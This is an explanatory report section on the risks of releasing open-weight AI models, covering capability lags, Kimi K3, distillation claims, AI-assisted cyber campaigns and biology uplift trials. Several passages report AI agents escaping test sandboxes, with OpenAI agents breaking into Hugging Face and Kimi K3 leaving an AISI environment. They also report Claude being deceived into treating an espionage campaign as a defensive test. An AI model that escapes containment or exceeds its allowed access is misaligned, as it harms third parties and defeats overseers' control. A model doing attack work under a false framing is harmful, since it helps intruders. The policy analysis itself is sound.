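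| Releases | No new defenses | Defenders cut risk by 5% each time | Defenders cut risk by 10% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 1.25% | 0.95% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 1.55% | 0.90% |
| 20 | 6.73% | 2.41% | 0.82% |

Without new defenses, twenty acceptable releases multiply the risk almost sevenfold. Defenders can keep the risk constant by removing about 9% of it after each release. The objection is therefore strong only where defenses improve more slowly than models. It does not apply to a release that merely duplicates an existing model, because such a release adds no risk.

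One remedy is to measure every release against what was available on a fixed date, or to cap the total that releases add. With a cap of 2% and no new defenses, developers could publish seven models, but the eighth would exceed the cap even though it added proportionally no more than each of the others. Its developer would reasonably object to being blocked because of the previous seven.

If two companies publish equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference because the other model was available anyway. But the two releases together still raised the risk, so marginal risk is a better guide for one developer choosing alone than for a government deciding what all developers may release.

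### How far open models trail

The baseline also includes closed models, so their lead over open-weight models matters. The open–closed lag is the time the best open-weight model takes to match the best closed model's capabilities.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged behind the leading closed models by an average of four months. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For every day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, they resampled the benchmark scores many times, and they treated the closed model as not significantly better if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

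That is a lenient test. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on April 20, scored 151.6 on the index, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 18 (153.5). By score alone, it was at least five months behind on the day it came out.

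The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured only hacking skill. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them carry out simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

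In September, Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a nonprofit that scores models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long a human would take. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling for closed models, so they can manage tasks 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This is doubtful, as Epoch AI found the lag growing slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4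 months behind*.

Hugging Face published Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) on November 30. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* that the review puts the lag behind closed models at two to five months, based on a composite ranking called AI World. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two longer lags from the same autumn, one for cyber capabilities and one for a test of reasoning about furniture-assembly photographs.

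| Source | Published | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Composite of many benchmarks | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated network attacks | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed half the time | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
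| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Composite of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| Hugging Face, as reported by 凤凰网 | November 2026 | AI World composite ranking | 2–5 months |

The lags are shorter on composite measures than on specialized ones. The cyber figures are therefore more relevant to concerns about cyberattacks, and they suggest that defenders have somewhat more time than the headline figure of four months.

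### Why equal scores can mislead

Developers can train a model to score highly on well-known public tests without making it equally good at other work. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively, because their models tend to do worse on tests with private questions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a poor setup can lower the scores.

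Closed developers also withhold some of their best models for safety or business reasons. Epoch AI can compare only models with enough public results, so the frontier may be further ahead than its index shows.

A lag in months doesn't show how far ahead the leader is, either. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model at that time, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60.

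An overall score can also hide large weaknesses. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% on a test that required finding several facts in a million tokens of text, while DeepSeek's open V4-Pro scored 41%. A company that needs a model to search long contracts would not consider the two close. Conversely, 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 at designing simple web pages and cost less than a tenth as much per token.

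The benchmark gap between closed and open models fell from 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 to nearly zero after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, then widened to 3.3, according to figures from Mozilla's first edition described in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. That is probably an exaggeration, but it shows that the near-tie on benchmarks meant little to many paying users. Cloutier and colleagues think newer models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that customers pay Anthropic for.

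The published lags mostly compare models running on data-center machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics chip took up to a year to match the frontier. This longer lag is more relevant to someone who wants to run a model at home, where no company can monitor its use.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 brought these questions to Washington in the summer of 2026. Moonshot offered the model as a service on July 16 and released the weights on July 27. K3 was the largest open-weight language model at the time, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, or 2.7 trillion according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). It uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. The files take up about 1.56 terabytes,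 and Tom's Hardware notes that vLLM's developers call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run them.

K3 was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The output price was 30% of Fable 5's $50, but The Decoder put K3's average cost per task at about $0.94, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and half that of Claude Opus 4.8.

On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 handled real work. Mozilla collected fuller results, mostly from vendors' own tests, which put K3 close to the best closed models in some kinds of work and clearly behind in others. K3 scored 88.3 against Sol's 88.8 on command-line tasks, and 81.2 against Fable 5's 86.6 on real software-engineering problems. In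 blind comparisons of website code, developers ranked K3 first. In expert-graded professional work, K3 was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, that means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

The gap was much larger in offensive hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3 on exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% and that K3 fell far short of them, though it beat GLM-5.2 and did not refuse to help with the attacks. CAISI had earlier judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

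K3's marginal risk in this field therefore depends on which models it is compared with. It gave attackers more capability than GLM-5.2 had a month earlier, and less than the best closed models but with fewer obstacles. The extra capability might soon have become available anyway. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model three days after K3's launch and promised to release it openly too.

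### The distillation dispute

In distillation, a developer sends another model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can transfer some of the other model's skills without access to its weights, and at much lower cost than developing those skills independently.

On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). His statement is weaker evidence than the information itself would be.

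Earlier incidents make the accusation more plausible. Ynetnews' *Anthropic claims Chinese firms copied Claude model used by Pentagon* reported that Anthropic had alleged that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fake accounts to send Claude over 16 million queries. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that users had noticed the older Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. But a model could pick up that habit from Claude's answers posted online, and neither incident shows what went into K3. K3 could also be innovative even if it was partly distilled. Morningstar reports praise for its innovation, and Claude's answers would not have shown Moonshot how to design a model of that size.

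If the claim is true, the lag is short partly because closed developers sell access to their models. Keeping weights private would then protect a capability less than it appears to, and less than withholding the whole model from the public. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness at exploits. That would make sense if closed models refused requests for exploits and so left little to copy, but less training on cybersecurity would have the same effect.

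The accusation also gave the US government a way to oppose Moonshot without opposing open weights. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open models the same week. This distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models.

### What a short lag implies

Skeptics can treat a lag of a few months as proof that restriction achieves little. If one company withholds a model's weights and another publishes an equal model four months later, the first has delayed public access by four months and denied the benefits to people who would have used the weights during that time.

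This is a good argument against expecting much from one company's restraint, but it is weaker against a rule that binds every developer. The lag between open-weight models and the frontier is short only while someone keeps publishing strong models, and few companies can train them. If they all stopped releasing weights, the best open-weight model would fall further behind each month. The skeptic therefore also has to argue that such a rule can't be achieved, especially in China, where most of these companies are.

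A moderate is more likely to see the lag as time to prepare. AISI describes it as a few months in which defenders who can use the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards. In April 2026, the institute saw some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had ever recorded, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would reach equal skill between August and November. AISI cautioned that its measurements did not predict whether open models would reproduce those jumps. However, AISI official Andrew Strait had warned in June that they could soon do so, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

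The window helps only defenders who can act within it. A browser maker can send a fix to its users in days. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, who points out that a hospital can't change as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can switch tactics in a week.

For people with the high-risk view, a short lag between closed and open models means that a dangerous capability in a closed model will probably be public within months, even if its developer never releases the weights. They can agree with skeptics that one company's restraint achieves little, but conclude that governments must intervene before anyone trains such a model. This is one reason to limit training, as Scher and colleagues propose, instead of only regulating releases.

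Their argument is strongest for capabilities that nobody can prepare for in half a year, such as help with making a new pathogen. But how far open models lag in biology is uncertain, because none of the published figures measures biological capability separately and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. K3 is strong at coding but did poorly on exploits, which suggests that open models may take longer to match some dangerous capabilities than ordinary ones.

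## Cyberattacks and cyber defense with open models

When a developer publishes a model that is good at finding software flaws, both attackers and defenders can download it. The offense–defense balance refers to whether a capability that both sides have helps attackers or defenders more. In software, this balance varies, and recorded attacks show some of the factors that affect it.

### The offense–defense balance in software

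An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so a defender has to close them all. Suppose a model can find 20 usable flaws in a hospital's systems, and the hospital has a 95% chance of closing each one in time. The chance that it closes all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that to 95%, the hospital would need a 99.7% chance of closing each flaw.

This calculation treats the flaws as independent, which often makes the defender's position look worse than it is. Two people who run the same model on the same program will probably find many of the same flaws. If the defender runs the model first and fixes the flaws it finds, an attacker who runs it later will have far fewer left to exploit. Defenders who own the code can also read source code that attackers may never see, test a product before releasing it, and redesign a part that keeps failing.

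But most organizations run software that someone else wrote, so they have to wait for the maker's fix and then install it. Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw. Suppose attackers need 10 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and the hospital needs 30 days to install the fix, leaving it exposed for 20 days. If AI halves both times, the exposure falls to 10 days. If AI halves only the attackers' time, because the hospital can't shut down its equipment for maintenance any sooner, the exposure rises to 25 days.

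Many attackers already move faster than that. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) studied attacks from the first half of the year on flaws with published demonstration code, and found that 88% of the attacks it observed came within 48 hours of the code's release. The figure leaves out flaws that attackers never exploited. The company's researchers also think that the most capable models are probably increasing the number of flaws that become public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*. This helps defenders only if they can install the additional fixes.

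The balance also depends on how skilled the attackers are. A new model lets an expert group attack more targets, but the group could already have broken into any one of them. A novice may become able to carry out attacks that were previously beyond their skill. If novices gain the most, a release increases the number of capable attackers, and small organizations that experts ignored become more likely targets.

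Who gets a capability first also matters. The reporters Ding and Anderson describe how selected organizations can use Anthropic's Mythos Preview for defensive work, and the lag in hacking skill that AISI measured gives these organizations a head start. If the best model for finding flaws were open, everyone would get it on the same day.

### The DeepSeek campaign of October 2026

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (October 29, 2026) describes attacks by Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked espionage group that used DeepSeek and another commercial language model. Over 11 days from October 17, the group attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. Its targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers, and American defense and semiconductor companies.

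The number of successful attacks is less clear. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organizations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 of its targets, or roughly 70%. The larger figure includes intrusions for which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence in its evidence.

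The group used ARTEX, an open-source program that connects a language model to hacking tools. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so the operator chooses one and sets a goal. The model then plans the work, divides it among several agents and selects the commands they run. The agents keep a shared record of what they find.

The model mainly added speed and volume. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work against hacking groups, told CyberScoop that a person typically types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The damage probably did not grow in proportion, since the agents made many attempts and switched approach when one failed. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's assessment that one operator could probably use a wider range of techniques on more targets at once than when working by hand.

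People still directed the campaign. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the techniques were familiar and that transcripts recovered by CrowdStrike show an operator giving instructions in Chinese at decision points. In one case the operator gave the agents login keys that a Greek government body had probably not changed since 2022. Changing the keys would have blocked that route whether or not the defenders used AI.

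This was the first time CrowdStrike had seen Vapor Panda use AI tools, and the group widened its targets to include drug, semiconductor, nuclear and defense companies. The model may not explain the whole change, because the group may have received new orders at the same time. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Meyers told Korean reporters that the danger is faster and larger attacks of existing kinds, which organizations can still detect if they monitor their systems around the clock. CrowdStrike sells that kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in the advice, but the group's familiar techniques support his point.

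The campaign shows that attackers found a DeepSeek model useful, but not that they needed its weights. DeepSeek also sells access to its models as a service. If Vapor Panda used that service, the company could in principle have noticed the requests and closed the account, and weak monitoring would be a better explanation than open weights. If the group ran the model on its own machines, no company could have stopped it. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the group may have done this to save money, but does not establish that it did.

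Cost is a plausible motive. In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion input tokens. At Moonshot's launch price for Kimi K3 of $3 per million input tokens, that would cost $4,200 before any discount, not counting output. A cheaper model makes it much easier to attack 200 targets at once. Competition among hosting companies tends to keep open models cheap, so releasing the weights may have helped the attackers even if they never downloaded them.

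### Other recorded misuse

ARTEX has since spread well beyond one group. On November 13, the FBI warned that a variety of attackers had used it since at least August and that it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. One set of attacks took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike said the attacker was probably one person in China, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. This case fits the worry about less skilled attackers better than Vapor Panda does, although that person could be an expert.

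The FBI examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's Flash family well ahead. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the bureau's explanation that these models are capable and fairly cheap, and show no noticeable safeguards when the user presents the work as a security test. A closed service with the same price and lax safeguards might have attracted the same people, but only until its developer tightened the safeguards.

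The history of ARTEX shows that withdrawing code achieves little. Its developer took the code offline on October 8, after reports of abuse, and Vapor Panda began its campaign nine days later. Copies and a commercial edition continued to circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet, though legitimate security testers may run some of them.

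TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, had earlier found that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The groups favored DeepSeek for its performance, low running cost and weak safeguards. TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a more powerful model that it believes is too expensive for hackers to run. If so, hardware prices limit misuse of the largest open models for now. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, and other changes in the groups' activity may also have contributed to the increase in attacks.

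Attackers have also misused closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic announced it had disrupted a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group against about 30 targets. Paul Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack* (2025) reports that the group deceived Claude into treating the operation as defensive testing, and that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work independently. NDTV reports that a Chinese group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems, and that a small company selling hacking tools consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

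| Attack | Model | Known scale | Who could cut off the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, 2026 (CrowdStrike) | Mostly DeepSeek, plus an unidentified commercial model | More than 200 targets | Depends on whether the group ran DeepSeek itself |
| Attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, 2026 (Help Net Security) | Unnamed model on the attackers' own server | Several countries | Nobody, if the attackers held the weights |
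| State-sponsored campaign, 2025 (Paul Weiss) | Claude | About 30 targets | Anthropic, which did |
| Intrusion at a Taiwanese technology company (NDTV) | Claude Code | One company | Anthropic |
| Attack on a Western think tank (NDTV) | ChatGPT | One organization | OpenAI |

The DeepSeek campaign reached far more targets than the Claude campaign a year earlier, but the difference is weak evidence about open weights because models and the software around them improved a great deal in between. Anthropic's intervention may also have limited the Claude campaign's reach, which would be a point in favor of closed models, but nobody knows how many targets the group would otherwise have reached.

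The record probably also understates misuse of open models. The developer of a closed model can search its own logs. Anthropic analyzed 13,873 observations of malicious activity and found that using agents to coordinate an attack set the most dangerous users apart. Nobody has comparable logs for models that people run privately, so investigators learn about misuse of these models only when attackers leave traces, as Vapor Panda did. The South Korean security company Genians found several indications that the North Korean group Kimsuky had experimented with locally run models, but investigators can learn little from such signs about what the models did.

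Closed services don't reliably stop attackers either. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon's security researchers recorded a campaign in which attackers stole paying customers' access keys and used them to run models that searched for more keys. Attackers can also combine models. The security firm Deepwatch describes a campaign in which the operators gave DeepSeek the restricted parts of the work and Claude Code the rest. The open model's marginal risk in that campaign came from doing the work that Claude's safeguards blocked.

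### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to an independent investigation by METR. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably caused it. Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because hosted models blocked the forensic work.

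An investigator has to show the model the attackers' code and ask what it does. A hosted model might refuse because an automatic filter may not be able to distinguish this from a request for help with an attack, and the investigator may not have time to apply for an exemption. A model on the company's own servers has no outside filter, and the company does not have to send evidence about its weaknesses to anyone else.

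The breach shows that keeping a model's weights private does not contain the model if its developer fails to isolate it, and that safeguards can hinder the people they are meant to protect. Both points favor open weights. But neither banning open-weight releases nor increasing them would have prevented this attack, because the danger arose inside the developer's own testing.

One successful investigation also does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than a typical victim, and it needed a model that was good at analyzing attacks, not necessarily at carrying them out. The developer of a closed model could have met the same need by approving emergency responders in advance. But this would help only approved organizations, and smaller ones are likely to be left out.

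Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3, an open model, also broke out of an AISI testing environment, although it did not try to break into other companies' websites. OpenAI could restrict its model afterward, but Moonshot could not have recalled K3 after releasing the weights.

### Whether openness helps defenders

A week after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, technology companies published a joint letter defending open weights. The many signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24, include Meta, Nvidia, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and OpenAI. The letter accepts that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It adds that many teams can examine an open model and fix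 its weaknesses, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, replied within days on the company's website. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and opposed banning them. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". He also doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

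The letter and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. The letter claims that open models broaden defensive capability, which could be true even if they help attackers more. Amodei denies the stronger claim that open models help defenders more than attackers, which the letter mostly implies rather than argues. His main example is biology, where he expects defense to take years, so it does not show that attackers have the advantage in software. Both sides also have commercial interests, since many signatories sell chips, hosting or software for use with open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

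The Hugging Face investigation supports the letter's claim that defenders sometimes need a model without someone else's restrictions. The letter's comparison with open-source software is less convincing. A programmer can read faulty code and correct it, and the project can send the correction to everyone. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, and a corrected model does not replace the copies that attackers keep. Researchers can still learn from an open model and build outside defenses, such as better filters, but this is slower and less direct than fixing the model.

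The attacks through ARTEX support Amodei's doubt, since they show attackers quickly benefiting from cheap models with weak safeguards. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. These numbers cover only what one company saw, and investigators may have become better at recognizing such attacks. Successful attacks also tend to become public more often than prevented ones, so a list of incidents would look bad even if defenders were becoming more effective.

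On this evidence, neither side has shown whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. The letter's argument is stronger for organizations that write their own software or can install fixes within hours, because they can use a new model before most attackers do. Amodei's argument is stronger for the many organizations that take weeks to install a fix. A release can therefore make a large technology company safer while making a small hospital less safe. Whether total harm rises or falls depends on how much the hospital can rely on suppliers to protect it.

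Skeptics can point out that the October attacks used known methods, and that ordinary defenses such as monitoring and new login keys still work against them. That is a good reason to spend on those defenses, but organizations may not adopt them in time. A moderate would mainly want to know whether a particular model lets attackers do something that existing models don't. Vapor Panda's campaign doesn't show that DeepSeek does, since no one has compared it with the same campaign run on another model.

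### Reduced cyber functions in Chinese models

Some Chinese developers have responded by changing the models they release. In autumn 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI released models with weaker offensive skills and better defensive ones, according to Ding and Anderson. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and Tencent later reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Z.ai instead carried out security reviews and warned organizations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3.

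The companies had both regulatory and safety reasons to do this. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed to ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, thinks Beijing increasingly regards such capabilities as strategic assets. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, cited safety, saying that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm. A company that expects a ban has reason to comply early whatever it thinks about safety.

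Leaving material out of training should be a safeguard that withstands fine-tuning better than refusals do, because an attacker has less to recover from a model that never learned a skill. Someone with suitable data could still try to teach the model that skill. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers the approach a good balance between cost and effectiveness but says no existing method can remove the risk completely.

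Developers also can't fully separate a model's ability to attack from its ability to defend. Finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it, and both require an understanding of code. A developer can try to remove knowledge of the later steps of an attack, but investigators need some of that knowledge to recognize what an intruder did. If developers remove too much of it, open models may no longer be much help to the next company in Hugging Face's position either.

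The reductions do not affect models that are already public. Ding and Anderson do not name DeepSeek, whose Flash models dominate the FBI's findings, among the companies that have made them. Attackers will probably prefer a reduced model over an older one only when its better general abilities make up for its weaker hacking skills. The gap between old and reduced models should therefore become less useful to defenders as coding ability improves, unless developers limit offensive skill in each new generation.

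Alibaba went further and kept the weights of the full version of its latest flagship Qwen model private. This is a considerable loss because Qwen has been among the most downloaded families of open-weight models, and security teams can't run the flagship on their own servers. Both security teams and attackers still have the older Qwen models.

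## Biological weapons, and whether safeguards survive release

Open-weight release is hardest to defend in biology. A software company can send its users a fix within days, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to one person at a time. Meanwhile, a contagious pathogen would keep spreading from person to person without further effort from the attacker who released it.

### The attacker's advantage

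If an outbreak starts with 10 cases and the total doubles every week, it reaches 10 × 2²⁰, or about 10.5 million, after 20 weeks. Regulators authorized the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines roughly 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. If early detection, masks and isolation stretch the doubling time to three weeks while a vaccine is being developed, the total after 20 weeks is only about 1,000. But these measures work only if someone notices the outbreak early and most people cooperate.

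Dario Amodei bases much of his doubt about open weights on the asymmetry between biological attack and defense. In his July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, he worries that sufficiently capable models could help attackers use widely available materials to quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons. He expects defense to take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American program behind several COVID-19 vaccines. He considers open weights potentially riskier here because their developers can't monitor or withdraw them.

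His argument depends on a model that can help with the hard parts of a biological attack, and on a pathogen that spreads from person to person. Several agents associated with bioterrorism, such as anthrax and ricin, would not cause a pandemic.

Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, finds the record of bioterrorism reassuring. He notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events is zero, and that the list leaves out people whom the police caught before they released anything. He also expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective, so that an anthrax mailing kills two people instead of one, before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He thinks governments would panic at the smaller increase and ban everything, long before anyone could wipe out whole towns.

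Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short period between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. There would then be no warning. If attempts happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, and the period lasts *t* years, the chance of no attempt is e^(−*rt*). With one attempt every two years and a period of one year, that chance is 61%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and if it raised the rate to two a year, the chance would fall to 14%. These rates are invented, but his reassurance depends on AI either leading many more people to attempt attacks or improving slowly. He adds that AI-assisted hacking will probably alarm governments anyway.

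The argument is also weaker for open weights than for closed ones. A frightened government can order a company to switch off a closed model the same day. It can ban further open releases but can't recall earlier ones, so the ban would come too late if a published model could already help with the larger attack. Investigators would also have to discover that the attacker had used AI, which is harder when the attacker ran the model privately.

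The risk that AI will help someone carry out a biological attack depends heavily on why past attackers failed. AI could remove the obstacle if they lacked expert advice, but it may not if they lacked practical skill, equipment or patience. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that several people who work on biological risk pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people and injured thousands in 1995 by releasing sarin, a chemical nerve agent that doesn't spread between people, on Tokyo trains. Specialists fear that AI could lower the barriers for the next group with similar intentions.

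### What trials with novices found

AI helps novices a great deal with biology work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Participants used either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models of 2025. With the models, they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

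Answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized laboratory trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day, five days a week, on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

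Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process. Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the actual rate in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

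For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by 1.32 gives about 8.7% with AI, but any rate from 4.5% to 15.5% is compatible with the data.

Some details suggest that the models did help. The share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the model group for 21 of the 22 recorded steps, and that group learned to grow cells about six days sooner. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the model group thought less of the models as the weeks passed. Hong and colleagues suggest that video conveys manual skills better than text, and that novices often can't tell when a model's answer is wrong.

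The models were often wrong. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, and the research organization RAND. They read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, and focused on a task whose first step, choosing materials, can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of 60 participants as having chosen correctly. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right materials, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

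If all 60 people had chosen the right materials and method, and had succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Bad advice still seems to explain part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect a new trial to find more uplift. But 17 of the 29 who chose correctly still failed, and better advice about materials would not have helped them.

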